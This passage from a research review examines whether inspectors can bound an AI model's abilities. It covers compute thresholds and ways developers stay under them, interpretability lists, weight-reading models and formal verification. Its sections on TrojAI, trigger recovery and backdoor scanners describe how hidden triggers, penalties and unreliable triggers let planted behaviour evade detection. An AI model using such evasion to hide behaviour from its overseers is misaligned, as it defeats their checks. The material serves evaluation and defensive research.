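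Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that the learning rate also has a large effect on the loss from rounding. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The study covered six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights and up to 15 trillion training tokens. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the loss from rounding rose quickly at first, then stayed roughly constant for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It did not rise sharply again until the developers lowered the rate.

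They then trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. Rounding harmed the finished models about equally, despite an eightfold difference in training length. Averaging the weights of several training runs also reduced the harm from rounding, so a developer could weaken the signal without training any less.

SmolLM3's plateau is a particular problem for an upper bound. To argue that a model lacks an ability because it had little training, an inspector must show that its training compute was at most some amount. If trillions of additional tokens can leave the trace unchanged, a model with a low reading may still have had extensive training.

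### Checking a training record against the weights

An inspector could ask the developer for a record of the training run and repeat parts of the run instead of estimating its compute. Suppose the developer of a model like Llama 3 8B has kept 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), along with the training text in order, the settings and the random numbers. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. The inspector then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains the earlier one on the text recorded for that interval and compares the result with the later one.

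Each of these segments would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so repeating 30 of them would use 3% of the original training compute. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would miss all of them about 4% of the time. The inspector also has to check that the last checkpoint matches the file under inspection. The first checkpoint must come from a published method of generating random weights, because otherwise the developer could have started from a model it had already trained in secret.

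Processors can round the same sum differently if they add the numbers in a different order, so the repeated segment of training won't match the original exactly. The inspector has to allow some difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit to invent checkpoints. Other evidence could make this harder. For example, if a model performs much worse when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, the inspector should question a training record that shows a high learning rate until the end.

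A complete and verified training record would set an upper limit on the compute used to train the weights from random initial values, which the weights alone cannot do. The limit excludes compute used to produce the training text. If a much larger model wrote that text, the record could pass every check and still omit most of the compute behind the model's ability. The method also depends on the developer's cooperation, and a leaked file comes with no record.

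### What a compute figure implies about ability

Suppose the inspector knows that a model's training took 10^24 FLOP. For a fixed training method, scaling laws use a model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on to predict its average error in guessing the next token. They don't predict when the model will be able to find a flaw in a program, and they change whenever somebody finds a better training method.

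Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured how fast methods improve. They fitted a scaling law to results from 2012 to 2023, covering 231 models and three standard collections of text. In this law, each passing year has the same effect as more weights and more data. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year (range 1.8 to 5.3). They considered only the initial training on text, not later improvements such as fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting.

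Other ways of measuring give faster rates. The Densing Law's doubling time of 3.3 months is about 12-fold a year, and if the number of training tokens stayed the same, the compute needed for a given score would fall at that rate too. The highest estimates, around 60-fold a year, describe how quickly later developers match a benchmark score that a leading model has already reached. Such figures include gains from better data, fine-tuning and learning from stronger models, so they measure something broader than Ho and colleagues did. The broader measure is more relevant to a bound on ability, because it doesn't matter to a safety evaluator which improvement made a model dangerous.

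Suppose the first model with some ability took 10^25 FLOP to train. The table gives the compute a later model would need for the same ability if each rate continued.

| Years later | Savings of 3-fold a year | Savings of 12-fold a year | Savings of 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

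After two years, the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 400. The last entry in the right-hand column is less compute than a billion-weight model would need to read 8 billion tokens, so the fastest rate surely can't continue for long for any one ability, though nobody knows where it would stop.

A claim that ability X takes at least 10^25 FLOP is true only for the methods available on a particular date. To use it, the inspector must know when training ended, which the weights don't show, and must assume that the developer had no unpublished method that was much better. The only support for the claim is that nobody is known to have achieved X with less compute, and the evidence about the smallest model that can have a given skill is weak in the same way.

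The kind of training data also matters. A model trained mainly on biological sequences could be dangerous in biology with an amount of compute that would be unremarkable for a general language model. US policy once set a compute threshold for such models a thousand times lower than for general models.

### Compute thresholds in law

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describe several rules and proposals that depend on training compute.

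| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to evaluate the model and report incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the government | Ended January 2025 |
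| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Coverage by the bill's safety rules | Vetoed |
| Treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for fine-tuning | Ban | Proposal |

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no known model had reached 10^26. The European Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, and it can classify a model below it as a systemic risk for other reasons. But the developer of a model below the threshold does not have to evaluate it for dangerous abilities unless somebody has another reason to examine it. The threshold therefore partly serves as an upper bound on capability, although nobody has shown that it is one.

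### Getting more ability from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to stay below a compute threshold without giving up much ability. One is to fine-tune an existing model. They cite three families of models in which fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute but could greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. One of these is Minerva, a language model that Google fine-tuned on mathematics. General ability rises more slowly, and they estimate a gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute toward the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original. That might be reasonable for general ability, but it would miss a small amount of fine-tuning on hacking or biology.

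Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order made clear whether to count the older model's compute when that model was itself below the threshold. Developers could also add weights to a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate would cut compute by 20% to 76%. With a 76% reduction, a model that would normally take 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall just under the EU threshold.

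The fourth way is to use more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it write longer chains of thought or try a problem many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rough rule that multiplying run-time compute by 10 improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above every threshold in the table, although the model's actual training compute was only a tenth of the EU threshold.

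How much training compute run-time compute can replace depends on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Programs can check answers to these tasks, which makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Ord points out that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of run-time compute. He also notes that developers were quickly raising this limit, and that OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the run-time compute of its smallest reasoning model.

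Whoever runs a model has to pay for run-time compute on every use. Ord therefore expects open models that rely on run-time compute to be less dangerous than equally capable models that put all their compute into training, since a thief or criminal group would have to cover the running costs. But someone who needs only one new exploit may be willing to pay them.

A regulator could add run-time compute to the threshold, but the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Ord instead suggests keeping the training threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of run-time compute. He concedes that this gives up some of the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the AI Act, the former US order and the UK's developing rules and found that none imposed obligations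 based on run-time compute.

A developer could also hide the compute. Rahman modelled training on many small groups of processors connected by ordinary internet links, with each group too small to require registration under the strictest proposal. He estimates hardware costs of $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The resulting models would be weaker than usual for that much compute, because the small groups have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25. If an inspector found that model's weights, the 20-tokens-per-weight rule would badly underestimate the compute, because the developer would have trained a small model on far more tokens than usual.

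### The case for thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds need compute only as an easy way to decide which models deserve closer attention, not as an upper bound on ability. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once the model is finished. The model can't lower the compute figure by underperforming. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares most developers any extra work.

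Ho and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, increases in compute contributed more to better performance than improved methods did, which gives some support for this choice of measure. Pistillo and Villalobos call compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and propose changing the counting rules rather than abandoning the thresholds.

According to Ansari, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not consistently increase with compute, while writers more sympathetic to compute thresholds accept that regulators must combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari considers thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own.

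The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold has to run tests or argue for an exemption, but a dangerous model that falls below it may not be tested at all. As training methods improve, more dangerous models fall below the threshold each year, so a regulator who wants to catch the same ability would have to keep lowering it. But developers also use more compute each year, so even a fixed threshold captures a growing number of models, and lowering it would capture more. The regulator then has to rely increasingly on tests to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, although a model's failure on a test is poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

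## Searching the weights for the mechanism behind a skill

Parameter count, depth and training compute don't show what a particular set of weights does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations the weights carry out. If they could list every feature a network detects and every circuit (a group of connected features that together carry out one step of a calculation), an inspector could search the list for the mechanism behind a skill. If the mechanism were missing, the inspector could conclude that the network lacked the skill without relying on its test scores.

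Like any other upper bound, this one requires that the list be complete and that the skill be impossible without a mechanism the inspector would recognise. The second requirement is easy to overlook. A 2023 study of small networks trained to add numbers around a clock face found that different networks used different methods. Someone who had searched for only one method would have wrongly concluded that networks using another couldn't add.

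Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a safety argument for looking inside models in a 2025 essay. People can use a huge number of tricks to make a model reveal what it knows, and developers discover each trick only by trying it. He hoped that developers who could see inside a model might instead "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have".

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic extracted many interpretable features from a small one-layer transformer. Nobody knew then whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported that the method had produced good features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but that their list was incomplete and they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

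### How researchers make the list

Because of superposition, in which features share neurons, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the vector x at one layer for each token. They then train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few components:

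*f = max(0, Ax + a)*

*x̂ = Bf + b*

Here f is a list of millions of numbers, most of them zero for any given token, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise

*|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)*

The first term rewards reconstructing the vector accurately, and the second rewards using few components. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of B is the direction the feature adds to the vector. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

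A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at a layer but not how the network computes them. To study the computation, researchers train a transcoder, which has the same form but predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input. They can then multiply the transcoders' matrices to see how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one.

An attribution graph combines these connections for a single prompt. Its points are the features active on that prompt, and its links show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final answer. For example, when the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values on that prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why the network attended to those tokens. They also add points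 for whatever the transcoders failed to predict.

All of these methods require running the network, so the list depends on the text researchers choose as well as on the weights. A feature that becomes active only after a secret phrase won't appear in recordings of text without the phrase, and random testing has the same limitation.

### What the lists leave out

The 12 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet came from Anthropic's largest autoencoder, which had room for 34 million. The autoencoders in that study left up to 35% of the variation in one middle layer's vectors unexplained.

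In 2024, OpenAI researchers measured the loss differently. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Whatever GPT-4 gained from the other nine-tenths therefore depended at least partly on what the autoencoder missed, which is where an evaluator worried about a model's most advanced abilities would have most reason to look.

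Attribution graphs also capture only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025. Their graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the feed-forward steps of a smaller 18-layer model with transcoders, the resulting model chose the same most likely next token as the original about half the time.

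The missing features tend to be those for rare concepts. *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the Claude 3 Sonnet research, notes that a concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether it gets its own feature. Anthropic's researchers expected that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion active features. Rare dangerous knowledge would therefore be among the last things the list included.

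In the same study, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. An inspector who took a missing feature to mean that the model didn't know the borough would have been wrong about roughly a dozen boroughs. The model may have represented these through combinations of more general features, or through features the autoencoder was too small to separate.

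The autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction, which limits what it can find. Olah revisited this assumption in *What is a Linear Representation?* after other researchers found features that need more than one dimension. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can still rebuild the vectors on this circle, but it may split the circle into several features, and an inspector looking for one feature might not recognise the pieces.

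### Whether a complete list is a realistic goal

Some leading researchers have stopped aiming for a complete list. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it made basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. In May, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued that interpretability would not reliably show whether a model is deceptive, partly because an analyst who finds nothing can't easily tell whether there was nothing to find. He still recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several.

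*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models. It found that probes could detect planted behaviours in language models effectively. Sparse autoencoders showed potential but had trouble isolating the features responsible unless researchers added methods that learn from labelled examples.

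Amodei was more hopeful and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most model problems. Such methods would be very useful, but they could still miss a dangerous ability, so they wouldn't be enough to establish an upper bound on it.

Another approach is to build networks whose mechanisms are easier to list. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models trained so that nearly all of their weights are zero. Each skill in these models uses few connections, which let the researchers isolate small circuits for simple tasks such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. They estimated that these networks take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary networks of the same ability. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, has since defended full understanding of neural networks as a long-term goal. Even if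 sparse training succeeds, it won't help an inspector who receives an ordinary model.

### Language models that read weights

A network's weights and architecture fully determine its behaviour, so Atkinson (2024) asks in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* why researchers don't train a program to turn weights directly into explanations. Much of the work in this area, including that of Schürholt and colleagues, has instead predicted training settings or test accuracy.

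In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues printed the weights of small networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task, what each network did. Astra named the game that each of four game-playing networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. From the middle layers of three character-level language models, it named the kind of text each had trained on in all six attempts. But in all four attempts, it failed to identify from the weights alone which of two fine-tuned models was sycophantic, meaning that the model repeated whatever answer the user suggested. For most of these tasks, Takehi and colleagues made only one to four attempts, and they reported no controls.

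Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on networks he had trained himself, and made more attempts at most tasks. He asked open questions, without listing possible answers, except in the comparison of two fine-tuned models.

| Question about the network | Number of weights | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Atari game does it play? | 13,586 | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
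| Which control task does it perform? | about 1,500 | 13 of 40 | A task with the same number of inputs and outputs |
| Which shape does it draw? | 28,000 | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| What kind of text did it train on? | 7.1 million | 5 of 15 | English |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 100 million each | 6 of 6 | None |

Claude recognised Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout in four attempts out of five. In Freeway the player moves a chicken up across a road, and Claude noticed that the network favoured every action that included "up". For Pong and Breakout it found the inputs with unusually large weights and matched them to published maps of the Atari console's memory, which it recalled from training. Kundu confirmed that the networks relied on those inputs. But the matching only works if somebody has published a map, so it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar task.

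Claude never recognised Ms. Pac-Man, although the network that played it averaged 909 points, against 272 for random play. Claude found the important inputs but remembered no map that fitted them, and guessed Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Frostbite or Asterix instead. An inspector relying on Claude to list the games these networks could play would have left out one that a network played well.

On questions about training data, Claude mostly gave the answer that would be most likely before seeing the weights. It answered "English" in all 15 language-model attempts, including ten on models trained on Python code or on Japanese in Roman letters. It estimated from its own calculations that the Python model used 75 to 100 different characters, against 26 to 38 for the others, but explained the difference away. The pattern was even clearer on the control tasks. Kundu had added unused inputs and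 outputs so that the network's shape wouldn't reveal the task, but the new shape happened to match a task called LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. After he changed the shape again, Claude named another task that matched it in 21 of 28 attempts, and the only correct responses were the seven that considered unused inputs.

Claude did better at finding mechanisms it already understood. A copying head is a part of the attention step that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps to repeat what followed. Claude found the copying head in all 15 attempts by multiplying weight matrices together, without running the network. It was less reliable with previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before. The strongest one in the Python model put about two-thirds of its attention there, but Claude missed it in all five attempts and wrongly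 reported that it was absent, because it had assumed that such heads must be in the first layer.

The six correct answers about sycophancy also need careful interpretation. Claude compared each sycophantic model with an otherwise matching model trained to answer correctly, but an inspector with only one model's weights could not make that comparison. Kundu also gave Claude the table that links weights to tokens, which may have made the task easier than Astra's. There were only three pairs, so random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

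### What the correct "untrained" verdicts show

A language model might name a plausible game for any set of numbers, so Kundu included ten untrained networks. Every prompt used the same words to allow the answer "untrained". Claude called all ten untrained and never gave that answer in its 84 attempts on the trained Atari and control networks, so it was not simply choosing it when unsure.

Kundu's other main control reordered the units inside each trained network without changing its behaviour. A reader that understood the network should give the same answer. Claude was right about the Atari game in six of eight attempts on reordered networks, similar to its 14 of 20 on the originals. Kundu considers this control too easy because reordering leaves the same set of numbers attached to each input and output, and Claude mostly read the weights one input or output at a time. He also read the code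 that Claude wrote in the experiments on larger networks, to check that it had not run the networks when the rules forbade it.

The ten verdicts come close to a proof of absence, since a network with random weights has no trained skills. But Claude reached them by recognising the usual methods of generating random weights. One common method draws every weight evenly from a range that depends on the number of inputs. For the first layer of the Atari networks, that range is about −0.09 to 0.09. Training pushes some weights far outside it. In one control network, the weights from a single input reached 17. An inspector could check the range with a few lines of code, without a language model.

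A trained network that lacks one particular skill has no such signature. Everything else it learned has made its weights far from random, so the inspector would have to examine all of that structure and show that none of it produces the skill. Claude's record on this harder problem consists of two cases, the Ms. Pac-Man network and the missed previous-token head. Even for untrained networks, ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, using a 95% confidence limit.

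The networks were also tiny by current standards. Claude received the Atari networks as text, at about 2.6 tokens per weight. Llama 3 8B in the same format would take up about 21 billion tokens, far more than any language model can read at once. For the larger networks in the table, Claude wrote programs to analyse the weights, and this approach could work on even larger ones. But a model with a trillion weights is 10,000 times larger than the models in the sycophancy test and has far more skills. No one has published a comparable test at that size.

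### Searching for behaviour that somebody planted

Researchers can measure how often a search method misses its target only if they know which models contain the target, which they can arrange by planting the behaviour themselves. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the largest effort of this kind, TrojAI, in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept a secret collection of clean and trojaned models, and competing teams submitted programs to tell them apart.

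The programme came to score detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without running any models, one simple detector learned which individual weights best separated known trojaned models from known clean ones, then scored new models on those weights. Reese and colleagues compare this detector with the best of the other detectors in several rounds of the competition.

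| Round | What the models did | AUC from weights alone | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Found objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Found objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Controlled an agent in a simple environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answered questions about text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Controlled an agent in a simple environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

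The models in rounds 10 and 13 did the same kind of task, but the detector was nearly perfect in round 10 and no better than chance in round 13. An inspector could not have discovered this drop from the weights. The evaluators could see it only because they knew which models had trojans.

A detector's AUC doesn't determine how many trojans it misses, because that also depends on how many false alarms its user accepts. For example, if the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 misses about 20% of trojaned models when it is set to flag 5% of clean models, and about 44% when it is set to flag only 1%. False alarms were a persistent problem in the programme, partly because ordinary training can leave a clean model with accidental shortcuts that behave like trojans.

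In one round with large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the four best teams' detectors all reached an AUC of 1.0. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, and in the worst case the AUC fell to roughly chance. Less reliable triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. An attacker doesn't need a trigger that works every time, so a perfect score on the standard test is weak evidence that a model is clean.

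Reese and colleagues also found that analysis of the weights alone got worse as models grew. A large network that does a simple task has spare capacity where a trojan can blend in. The programme only covered models with up to about seven billion weights. All of its language models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, which makes the problem much easier for someone who has the original, because the trojan must lie in the difference between the two sets of weights. The developer of a frontier model may have an earlier clean copy to compare with, but an outside inspector usually doesn't.

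Later methods try to recover the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two models with well under a billion weights each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. That result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 19%. Khilar also tested eight models whose training included a penalty intended to hide the trigger. Some part of each model's weights still ranked a trigger token first, but the overall ranking no longer did. An inspector who didn't already know the trigger would therefore have had the right token mixed in with many wrong ones.

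Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, runs the suspect model without a prompt and relies on it to produce parts of the backdoor trigger that it memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had backdoors with a fixed output, a miss rate of 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

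The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in unprompted text, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the hidden behaviour, and that text would not have triggered it.

If a miss rate of 12% held for new models, a clean scan would be useful evidence. An inspector who initially gave a model a 10% chance of containing a backdoor could lower that estimate to about 1.3%, assuming the scanner almost never raises false alarms. But the miss rate applies only to backdoors like those in the test, and attackers can use other kinds.

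It is even less clear that these results carry over to ordinary skills. Detectors can look for something unusual when a behaviour has been planted, but the ability to find flaws in software may use the same features as the ability to write it. To measure how often a detector misses such a skill, researchers would need many models that differ only in whether they have it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without biology documents come close to this for one subject, but they are far smaller than frontier models, and no one appears to have tested whether a detector can identify from the weights alone which of them lack the knowledge.

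## Mathematical proof that a network cannot do something, and why it is hard

Methods that search a network's internals can miss what they are looking for, partly because their lists of features are incomplete. A mathematical proof that a network never gives a certain output on a certain set of inputs rules out exceptions within that set, even for unusual inputs. Such a proof needs an exact description of the inputs and the forbidden outputs, and an argument that covers every input.

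### Stating the claim

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the standard form of such a claim. The verifier writes one set of inequalities for the allowed inputs and another for the outputs of interest, then asks whether any allowed input leads to such an output. For example, to prove that a network's output never goes above 5 when each of its ten inputs lies between 0 and 1, the verifier takes outputs above 5 as the outputs of interest and shows that no allowed input leads to one.

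Nobody can write the claim "this model cannot help anyone design a weapon" as inequalities on the network's output numbers, because whether a paragraph of chemistry the model writes helps someone depends on what that person already knows, what equipment they have and what they do next.

A developer could instead use a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if it classifies the output as dangerous and 0 otherwise. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this a catastrophe detector, and suggests building one from a group of strong language models that investigate each output together. The claim that the detector never returns 1 is mathematically precise. But a detector makes mistakes, and a model more capable than its detector could find dangerous outputs that the detector returns 0 for. A proof would also have to cover the detector's own calculations,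 which could be far larger than those of the model under inspection.

Some abilities are easier to specify. A computer can check whether an input crashes a given program, so "the model never writes an input that crashes this program" is an exact claim. But the claim covers only one program, and an evaluator worried about hacking cares about all the software people use.

### Checking a small network

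Consider a network with one input x, which lies between 0 and 4. It has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and its output is y = 3a − 3b. We want to prove that y never goes above 5.

Interval analysis carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here a lies between 0 and 4, and b lies between 0 and 3. The largest possible 3a is 12 and the smallest possible 3b is 0, so the upper bound on y is 12. The claim is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it, because the calculation combines the largest a with the smallest b and no single x produces both. Cutting the input range into eight pieces of width 0.5 is enough to prove the claim, since the upper bound is then 4.5 or less on every piece. But with ten inputs, each cut into eight, there would be about a billion pieces to check.

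The other approach uses the fact that each ReLU neuron, which sets negative values to zero, is either on or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the output is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds its maximum. In our example, a is always on. When b is off, y = 3x and x is at most 1, so y is at most 3. When b is on, y = 3x − 3(x − 1) = 3. The exact maximum is therefore 3. This took two cases, but a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification programs can rule out many combinations without examining them one by one, but Sälzer and Lange note that no known exact method scales to the large networks people use.

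### Why no method is fast on every network

A classic problem in computer science, 3SAT, shows why. It gives a list of conditions such as "X or Y or not Z" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. We can turn any such list into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x computes "not x", and

*1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)*

equals 0 when x, y and z are all 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. Adding up the results gives the number of satisfied conditions. For a list of 50 conditions, proving that the output never reaches 50 is the same as proving that no choice satisfies the whole list.

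A fast method that worked on every network would therefore solve 3SAT, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Computer scientists call problems at least this difficult NP-hard. The construction also has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1, since a network accepts any number in between. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues did not fully achieve this, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it. They then proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output and, separately, for networks in which every weight and bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its sum) is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. Limiting the number of ReLU neurons avoids the difficulty, but a limit low enough to help would exclude any useful language model.

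NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A particular network may be easy to verify, and the result does not show that language models resemble the networks built from 3SAT problems. But an inspector given an unfamiliar network has no guarantee of finishing in a reasonable time.

The result also shows the same asymmetry as passing and failing tests. If the output can go above 5, an input that makes it do so proves this. Sälzer and Lange prove that a short input of this kind always exists, so anyone can check it by running the network once. If the output cannot go above 5, no one knows of a kind of proof that is always short, and most specialists believe none exists.

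Interval analysis is fast, but it has limits that better engineering cannot remove. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) studied networks that sort points on a line into two classes and must give the same answer everywhere within some distance of each point. They constructed a set of three points for which every ReLU network, whatever its shape, satisfies some requirement of this kind that interval analysis cannot prove. They also studied nine points spaced two units apart, with alternating classes, where the network must give the right answer within half a unit of each point. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but interval analysis cannot prove it of any such network.

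In practice, an analyst can cut the inputs into smaller pieces, with the drawback described above, or train the network so that intervals work better on it, though such training also has a drawback. Mirman and colleagues reported that, on a standard set of small images, the best networks trained this way gave provably stable correct answers on about 60% of images, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly but without any proof of stability.

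Finding the few neurons responsible for a behaviour could spare an inspector from analysing the whole network, but the search can itself be computationally hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many versions of this problem for networks made only of feed-forward layers. In one version, the inspector supplies an input and a size limit, and asks for a set of neurons within the limit that gives the same output on its own. This is NP-hard, even for shallow networks. Many of the problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable, and some versions that require the set to work on every input are harder still.

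Some less ambitious questions are easy, such as which neurons are enough to produce a particular output. An inspector can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes, and those still on just before the change are enough. Switching off at least one of them would change the output, but many of the others may be unnecessary. This method explains a behaviour the inspector has already seen, not the unseen behaviour that a claim of inability is about.

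### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Worst-case results leave open whether knowing how a particular network works can shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on transformers small enough to check completely. The study trained 151 networks from different random starting points (seeds) to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. Each network had one layer, one attention head, a width of 32 and no feed-forward step. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

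There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. It takes about 140 trillion operations, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64. Gross and colleagues found it feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

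The researchers then worked out the mechanism from the weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the sequence contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, and if the other numbers are much smaller, it gets nearly all of it. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

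The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than copies of the worst one among them. Gross and colleagues proved that a one-layer network of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst possible order for each. It takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

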